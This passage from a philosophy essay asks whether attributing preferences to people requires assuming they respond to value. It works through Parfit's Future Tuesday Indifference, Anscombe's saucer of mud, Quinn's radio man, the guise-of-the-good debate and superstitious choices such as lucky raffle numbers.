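This suggests a *deflationary view* of human nature. On this view, human nature limits the preferences we may attribute to people only because of how human psychology typically works, and these limits imply nothing about what is good. The view holds that a state counts as a particular desire because of how it works in most members of the kind, and that we should presume a person's basic desires are of sorts common in her kind until we have evidence otherwise.

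The postscript supports only the claim about states. A rare desire might work in the same way in everyone who has it, and the calculator example gives us no reason not to attribute it. The presumption about common desires depends instead on Lewis's idea that our everyday understanding of people includes limits on what they can want for its own sake, such as a presumption against craving a saucer of mud. Elliott thinks these limits apply to human beings, and that Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires.

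### Dogs, cruel species and unusual people

Non-human animals provide some of the best evidence for the deflationary view. Many dogs roll in rotting fish. To find out why, we would study other dogs and perhaps wolves, not ask what is good about smelling of fish. A dog may distinguish between fresh and rotting fish in ways that no human would care about. Davidson avoids this example by holding that only creatures that communicate with others can have thoughts. But this is hard to accept, because it implies that a dog scratching at the door doesn't literally want to go out.

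Imagine an intelligent species whose members typically enjoy each other's pain. They walk for miles towards a cry, stay while the injured one suffers, and lose interest when he recovers. They enjoy a meal more beside a groaning neighbour than alone. The obvious interpretation is that they want to watch suffering. If we had to find a good aim behind everything they typically do, we might have to say they want to comfort the injured but are very bad at it.

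Davidson can let us attribute one horrible desire to these creatures because we share enough else with them. They also look for food, avoid falling rocks and draw sensible conclusions from what they see. But then the distinction between a meal beside a groaning neighbour and a meal alone is eligible for use in attributing preferences, even though the neighbour's suffering doesn't make the meal better.

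Someone could reply that what is good depends on the species, so watching suffering is good for these creatures. But if it is good because they typically want it, its value depends on their psychology and can't further limit which desires we attribute to them. If something else makes it good, we need to know what that is and why it should stop us from attributing a desire that explains so much of what they do.

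Unusual people are a more serious problem for the deflationary view. Suppose Ingrid spends most evenings alone and is in a state that, in nearly everyone else, amounts to fear of strangers. In her it causes no distress and only makes her enjoy a quiet house. If we apply the calculator example strictly, Ingrid is afraid of strangers, but she would deny it, and her behaviour gives us no reason to doubt her.

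Lewis acknowledges the intuition behind this objection, that Ingrid's state of mind shouldn't depend on what causes what in somebody else. He offers a compromise that allows exceptions but requires them to be rare. He also grants that it may be unclear which kind to use. Ingrid belongs to humankind, but perhaps also to a narrower kind whose members' brains work like hers. If the two kinds give conflicting answers, it may be indeterminate whether she is afraid. If human brains differ enough, the relevant kind may even shrink to a single person and the ways that person might have been.

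A deflationist could instead drop the strict rule and treat typical psychology as evidence, which facts about Ingrid can outweigh. This seems better, at least for someone who can tell us how she feels. Appealing to value wouldn't help, because we can't find out whether Ingrid fears strangers by asking whether solitude is good.

A deeper objection, which Hurley's account also faces, is that we can't appeal to typical human desires until we have interpreted human beings. An interpreter might claim that people typically want to be ill, and that they take medicine because they think it will make them worse. A defender of objective value can reply that health is worth wanting and illness isn't.

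The deflationist can also reply that this interpreter has to attribute beliefs that go against people's evidence, since people see patients recover after taking medicine. For strange desires that need no strange beliefs, such as wanting to be well until 2040, the deflationist can appeal to naturalness. For others, she can rely on our everyday presumption that people want things like food, company and esteem, which doesn't require her to call any of these things good.

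But no finite list covers everything that people intelligibly want. We understand someone who wants a room with a sea view, even if sea views were never on our list, because we can see what is attractive about them. This is the strongest point in favour of value-laden charity, and Lewis's wording gives it some support, since he asks for attitudes that we would consider reasonable for someone who had lived the life of the person being interpreted. Still, an interpreter can see what is attractive about a sea view only if he can imagine being attracted by it, and this ability is part of human psychology. He can use it to understand a gambler or a duellist without thinking that what they want is worth having.

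### Can charity use values without explaining them?

Some philosophers have a further reason to keep value out of charity. Beesley wants to explain practical reasons in terms of interpretation. On his proposal, a reason for acting is a set of attitudes from which the action follows, given what it takes for a person to be interpretable. For example, Emil's belief that the milk is tainted and his desire to stay well would together be a reason to pour it away. But if we need to know what is valuable before we can attribute desires to Emil, then using those desires to explain reasons and values would be circular.

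Beesley replies that charity is *constitutive* of interpretation, meaning that we can't interpret people without it. It is not a rule that we ought to follow. This distinction is correct, but it doesn't remove the circle. Perhaps nobody counts as a judge unless he aims at justice. That would be a constitutive requirement too, but we still couldn't explain justice as what judges aim at. Similarly, if interpretation requires us to find people responsive to value, we can't state the requirement without mentioning value, whether or not we describe it as something we ought to do.

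Requiring people to agree in their preferences doesn't solve the problem either. Beesley points out that this leaves open what they have to agree on, which could be happiness or schmappiness. On Davidson's view, the world fixes the contents of shared beliefs, and something has to do the same for preferences. Hurley thinks values do this, while Beesley appeals to brute facts about which distinctions interpretable creatures draw. A deflationist can appeal to biology and social history instead.

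Beesley also suggests that value might be nothing more than the fact that interpretable creatures have to prefer certain things. Limits on interpretation would then explain value, rather than the reverse. But this makes goodness depend on what minds need to be interpretable. If we could interpret only creatures with some taste for cruelty, we would have to conclude that cruelty was good. It would be more natural to conclude that minds have an unfortunate feature.

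Someone who doesn't want to explain reasons or values through interpretation has a simpler reply. She can assume that health is worth having when she interprets Emil, just as a chess commentator can use the rules to explain a move without explaining why chess has those rules. Her account would be circular only if she also said that health is worth having because people like Emil want it. Similarly, anyone who uses Williams's version of charity to explain what desires are can't then use desires to explain what reasons are. She has to explain reasons in another way or leave them unexplained.

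The objection therefore rules out combining value-laden charity with an explanation of value through interpretation, but it doesn't show that such charity is false. It doesn't support the deflationary view either, because a philosopher's hope of explaining reasons without presupposing any values is not evidence about whether Emil pours away the milk out of respect or disgust.

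## Can people care about distinctions that have no value?

We can recognise the concern that makes Emil pour away the milk, whether he fears for his health, honours the dead or feels disgust. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a man with a much stranger concern. He wants his future to be pleasant and cares equally about every part of it, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

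Parfit calls the man's indifference "a bare fact" and rules out the explanations that would make it sensible. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will feel the pain, and that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar.

The day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, so this man is an obvious problem for the view that only differences in value are eligible. A defender of that view could say that nobody can correctly interpret him as having this preference. Parfit thinks the man does have the preference and is irrational. Sharon Street thinks someone like him might just be unusual.

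### Could anyone have this preference?

The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday. Like anyone else, he prefers mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Wednesday. By transitivity, he prefers agony on Tuesday to agony on Wednesday, and these two options differ only in the day.

An interpreter who may distinguish alternatives only by their value has to treat the two agonies as the same alternative. The interpreter must then conclude that the man prefers agony to mild pain and also mild pain to agony, which is inconsistent. But the man consistently follows one rule when he books his operations, and anyone who knows the rule can predict what he will do.

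We could also check whether he cares about the day itself or something that usually goes with it. When it is ten on Tuesday morning in Auckland, it is still Monday in Honolulu. If hospitals in both cities offer him the same operation at that moment, he should choose Auckland. If he only believed that surgeons were gentler on Tuesdays, he would ask about the surgeons.

It is therefore hard to deny that someone could have this preference. Hurley's view can allow for it, because it requires only that most of a person's distinctions be familiar. The man wants pleasure and avoids pain in most of his life, and we understand his indifference as an exception to a concern we share. But if the limit applies only to a person's concerns as a whole, we can't use it to show that a particular distinction is ineligible.

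Parfit calls the man irrational, by which he means open to rational criticism, because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. Someone might have a reason to choose a worse pain, such as penance or a wish to become tougher, but this man has none. Parfit compares him with two less bizarre people:

- One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time over two weeks of pain in eleven months' time, because the three weeks count as only one and a half.
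- Another man gives generously when a flood affects people within a mile of his home, but cares little about people a mile and a quarter away.

Many people care more about the near future or their own community. The men in Parfit's examples have cruder versions of these attitudes, and he criticises them for drawing an arbitrary line based only on position in time or space.

We can attribute these attitudes fairly easily with the right evidence. Parfit specifies that the second man isn't following a policy of limiting his giving, since such a policy could produce the same donations. To tell the difference, we could see how he reacts to news of a flood just outside the mile. If he is upset but gives nothing, he probably has a policy. If he doesn't care, Parfit's description is probably right. We can work this out before criticising him, as Broome's requirements of indifference allow.

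### Street's defence

Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that a person like this may not seem irrational once we imagine him in detail. Richard Chappell disagrees in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which describes the two versions of the case that Street considers.

In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges agony for Tuesday to spare himself a lesser pain later in the week, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. His preferences on the two days conflict, almost as if someone else took over his body every Tuesday. This version is close to Parfit's own description, but the conflict makes it harder to say what is wrong with the indifference itself.

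In the other version, a man called Indy has the same attitude all week, including on Tuesdays. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he goes through a weekly cycle in which he still feels pain on Tuesdays, but with the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals, so he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way. It therefore seems quite sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

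This story gives Indy a reason to distinguish pains that make him suffer from pains that don't. Knowing whether a pain will fall on a Tuesday only helps him predict whether it will make him suffer. Chappell points out that if Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped troubling him and work out that it must be Tuesday.

Chappell then separates the two distinctions with a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the machine would make him believe that it is Wednesday, so his detachment wouldn't help. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he really is indifferent to it, but he no longer seems reasonable, so Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational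 as ever.

This is a good objection to using Indy as a defence of Parfit's man. But it doesn't prove that someone who chooses the machine on Tuesday is irrational, because he might know all the facts, have consistent preferences and be content with his choice. To criticise him, we need a standard that doesn't come from his own attitudes, and a Humean will deny that there is one. Both sides can still agree that he has the preference, even though they disagree about whether to criticise it.

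Indy does suggest a sensible method for interpreters. If someone always books painful operations on Tuesdays, we should first look for a difference that most people would care about, such as how much he suffers, though we may not find one.

### Mud and radios

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is the source of the saucer of mud that Lewis later used. A man says he wants one and, when asked what for, replies that he doesn't want it for anything and just wants it. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, explains that Anscombe leaves us to either find out what the man sees as desirable about the mud or conclude that he is talking nonsense. Anscombe says something similar about a man who carefully spreads all his green books on the roof and says he has no particular reason.

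Anscombe adds a requirement, quoted in Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981), that the good a person sees in something "must really be one of the many forms of good", even if the thing doesn't have it. A man may be wrong to think that mud will cure his rheumatism, for example, but relief from pain has to be a real good. This requirement is hard to accept in general, since we can understand a duellist who fights for honour without deciding whether honour is a form of good.

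Anscombe may not have intended a rule for everything people do, since, as Yao notes, she allows that someone can doodle for no reason. Parfit is more lenient about whims. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants parsley on the moon because he likes the idea, and calls this "an excellent whim". If liking the idea is enough, we could understand a man who wanted mud because he liked the idea of it, though Anscombe's man doesn't give even that reason.

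Warren Quinn's best-known example is a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio within reach. He doesn't want to hear music or news, or to achieve anything else. The example comes from *Putting rationality in its place* (1994), an essay about whether moral thought consists of beliefs that can be true or of attitudes such as desires. Quinn concludes that a mere disposition to act gives a person no reason to act, and that desires can make actions reasonable only because they involve seeing something as good. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, says the most obvious thing the man lacks is any idea of the point of what he does.

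But the man may have a preference even if he has no reason for it. Quinn's example could describe either of two men. One reaches for any radio beside him, the way his leg kicks when a doctor taps his knee. He won't cross the room for a radio and doesn't mind if its battery is flat. The other crosses the street to turn on a radio, carries spare batteries, and will pay £5 more for a hotel room that has one. The first man has a reflex, and nothing suggests that he ranks anything. The second ranks having the radio on above having it off, and weighs this against money and effort. We should attribute a preference to the second man even if he sees nothing good about having the radio on.

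Philosophers also disagree about whether a desire is just a disposition to act. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, Pineda-Oliva argues that a desire is basically a disposition to bring about what one desires, and he defends this view against Quinn's example. He also objects that rival theories can't explain why desires end. Once the radio is on, a person stops wanting to turn it on, though having it on may seem as good as before. *Whimsical Desires* (2007) argues that people can want things without being disposed to do anything, including things that no action could bring about. An interpreter can allow for such desires by looking at more than action. If Ruth wishes that the moon were green, she may know this only from a pang of disappointment when she looks up, and we may know it only because she tells us.

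### Wanting what is bad

Many philosophers have held that people desire only what seems good to them in some way, a thesis known as the *guise of the good*. It implies that something is missing when a man wants mud but sees nothing good about it. Boswell discusses a version that applies only to actions done for a reason, while other versions apply to all desires. On some versions, a person has to believe or perceive that what she wants is good. On others, wanting something is itself a way of seeing it as good, just as believing something is a way of taking it to be true.

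Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979) calls the thesis "clearly and simply false". Stocker points out that someone in a foul or desperate mood may want to destroy something precious to himself or others because destroying it would be bad. Spite can also make harm itself attractive. Suppose a man cuts down his own pear tree because his neighbours love its shade. He will miss the pears, and he would have left the tree alone if the neighbours had hated it.

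A defender of the guise of the good can reply that the spiteful man must see some good in his aim, perhaps the exercise of power over his neighbours. We may well find evidence of this, but we shouldn't assume it in advance. Yao considers the proposal that the guise of the good is purely *formal*, meaning that it doesn't restrict what people can want. This would protect it from Stocker's cases, but it couldn't explain why wanting mud is unintelligible. If the spiteful man counts as seeing something good in his aim just because it is his aim, so does the man who wants mud.

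David Velleman's "The Guise of the Good" (1992) argues against the comparison between desire and belief. Believing something involves trying to be right about whether it is true, which is why imagining that it is raining isn't believing it. But Velleman denies that wanting something involves trying to be right about whether it is good. A person in despair may be drawn to something because it is bad, and he needn't be mistaken about its value.

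Another objection, which Boswell traces partly to Velleman, is that animals and small children want things without having the concept of good. Boswell is optimistic that they can still see things as good. But if a dog sees rotting fish as good just by finding it attractive, the thesis that we desire only what seems good is close to the claim that we desire only what attracts us.

Even an action that seems right to the person doing it may not be intelligible. Boswell describes a real man, Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming and knelt in front of it. He didn't remember being sad and said he had never considered suicide before, but the thought that he should kneel there "seemed to make perfect sense". The driver stopped in time and asked what he was doing, but Dave had no idea, and twenty-five years later he still couldn't explain it. His case supports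 Kieran Setiya's argument that seeing an action as good isn't enough to make it intelligible. Boswell replies that the person must see some particular good in the action.

Boswell also imagines that Dave later discovers in therapy that he had been asking for his father's forgiveness. This would explain what Dave did, but the action would still have made no sense to him at the time. So what makes an action intelligible to the person who does it differs from what lets an interpreter explain it. We could attribute an unconscious wish for forgiveness to Dave given good evidence, even though he couldn't have given it as his reason.

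Compulsions are a different case. Yao describes someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who washes her hands seven times before leaving home. She may see nothing good in this, and Yao says we wouldn't call her motivation a desire. Perhaps we also shouldn't say she prefers to wash seven times, if she would gladly be rid of the urge. But we still need the distinction between six washes and seven to describe her motivation, because she stays at the sink after six and leaves after seven.

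As an alternative to the guise of the good, Yao proposes that people can desire only what human beings find naturally attractive, whether or not it seems good to them. She calls things that don't attract us *adesirable*. Her view explains spite and cruelty better than the guise of the good does, since power and destruction can attract people who see nothing good in them. But it resembles the limit based on typical human psychology and has the same difficulty with unusual people. If someone craved mud, we would have to decide whether he lacked a human desire or whether mud was more attractive to human beings than we had thought.

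### Limiting distinctions without limiting desires

These objections to the guise of the good don't refute every view on which value limits attribution. Compare two such limits:

- *A limit on desires:* a person can prefer A to B only if A is better than B in some respect.
- *A limit on distinctions:* a person can prefer A to B only if A and B differ in some respect that matters to value.

Suppose a cruel host would rather see his guest in pain than comfortable, and the pain has nothing good about it. His preference violates the limit on desires, but it satisfies the limit on distinctions because pain and comfort differ in value. The same is true of the man who cuts down his tree, and of the imaginary species whose members enjoy a meal more beside a groaning neighbour. The groaning makes the meal worse, so a meal with it and a meal without it differ in value.

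The limit on distinctions is weaker because it says nothing about which of the two alternatives a person must prefer. But both limits, as stated here, are about real value, while the guise of the good is usually about how things seem. Someone may think that a raffle ticket with the number 7 is luckier than the others, so that it seems better to her although it isn't. The cases come apart like this:

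| Preference | Is the preferred thing really better in some respect? | Do the alternatives differ in value? | Must the preferred thing seem better to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cruel host prefers his guest to be in pain | No | Yes | No |
| A gambler prefers ticket 7 because she thinks it is lucky | No | No | Yes |
| Parfit's man prefers agony on Tuesday to agony on Wednesday | No | No | No |

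A defender of the limit on distinctions therefore doesn't have to explain away cruelty. But the limit excludes very little, because almost any two things that someone might offer Ruth differ in some way that matters. Mud can stain a tablecloth, for example, so having a saucer of mud differs in value from not having one, and the limit lets us attribute a craving for mud.

The limit matters mainly when two alternatives differ only in something like a date or a menu label. These are the cases that cause the emptiness problem, so the limit could still be useful. But the two agonies of Parfit's man differ only in their dates, and he seems to prefer one to the other, which is a problem for the limit's defenders.

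### Lucky numbers and rituals

Parfit's man is imaginary, but real people have lucky numbers, avoid cracks in the pavement and put on the left shoe first. In many of these cases, we needn't attribute a preference at all. *Beyond 'Rationalism'* (Bridges 2023) starts from Joseph Raz's observation that our reasons usually support several options equally well. Bridges argues that we can explain why someone did something without explaining why she did it rather than something else. If Ruth needs soup and takes the left of two identical tins, we can explain this by her need for soup, without supposing that she prefers the left one.

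Suppose a raffle has a hundred tickets at £1 each and a single prize of £100. Ruth pays £1.50 for number 7 when she could have had number 8 for £1. The obvious explanation is that she has a false belief about her chances. If she thinks number 7 has at least a 1.5% chance of winning, she expects it to win at least £1.50 on average. Her belief connects the distinction between the tickets to money, which has real value.

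We can test this explanation. If Ruth has this belief, she should accept a small bet that number 7 will win, at odds that reflect a 1.5% chance, even when someone else holds the ticket. Showing her how the organisers draw the tickets might also change her mind. If she refuses the bet, agrees that every ticket has the same chance, and still pays extra for number 7, the false belief probably doesn't explain her choice.

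A defender of value might then say that number 7 is better for Ruth because it comforts her, and comfort is a real good. This may be true, but the number comforts her only because she already cares about it. Parfit describes a similar case. A claustrophobic person's desire to get out of a safe room may be irrational, but it makes him intensely dislike being there, and that dislike gives him a reason to leave.

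If comfort of this kind makes a distinction eligible, value no longer does much to limit which distinctions are eligible. People often feel better when they get what they care about, whatever it is. Even the distinction drawn by Parfit's man would qualify if he felt a little satisfied on Monday evenings at having arranged his pain for Tuesday. It would then be eligible because he cared about it, which is close to what the moderate Humean proposed.

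The defender could instead exclude comfort that depends on already caring, but she would then need another explanation for Ruth's behaviour. She might say that Ruth unconsciously believes that number 7 is better. If an interpreter may add such a belief whenever needed, the value-based view fits whatever Ruth does, much as menu labels made any choices consistent. No behaviour could then be evidence for or against the view.

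The defender may reply that the view was never supposed to be testable. Perhaps we have to assume that people respond to value before we can attribute preferences to them, just as, in Davidson's comparison, we have to assume that "longer than" is transitive before we can measure length. This may be true of people's preferences as a whole. But we could say what Parfit's man preferred and predict his bookings without supposing that he saw any value in Tuesdays.

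A testable version of the view would let an interpreter attribute a false belief about value only if there was evidence for it besides the choice itself, such as the person saying she believes it, betting on it, or giving up the habit once persuaded that she is wrong. This version probably explains much superstition, but it may not explain all of it. Suppose a man touches every lamp post on his way home. He says sincerely that nothing bad will happen if he misses one, and touching them gives him no comfort or pleasure. He isn't distressed when he can't do it, but he will walk back twenty yards in the rain for a post he has missed, and he takes the longer of two routes if all its posts are within reach. The best interpretation may be that he prefers touching them all to missing one, though we have no evidence that he thinks touching them all is better.
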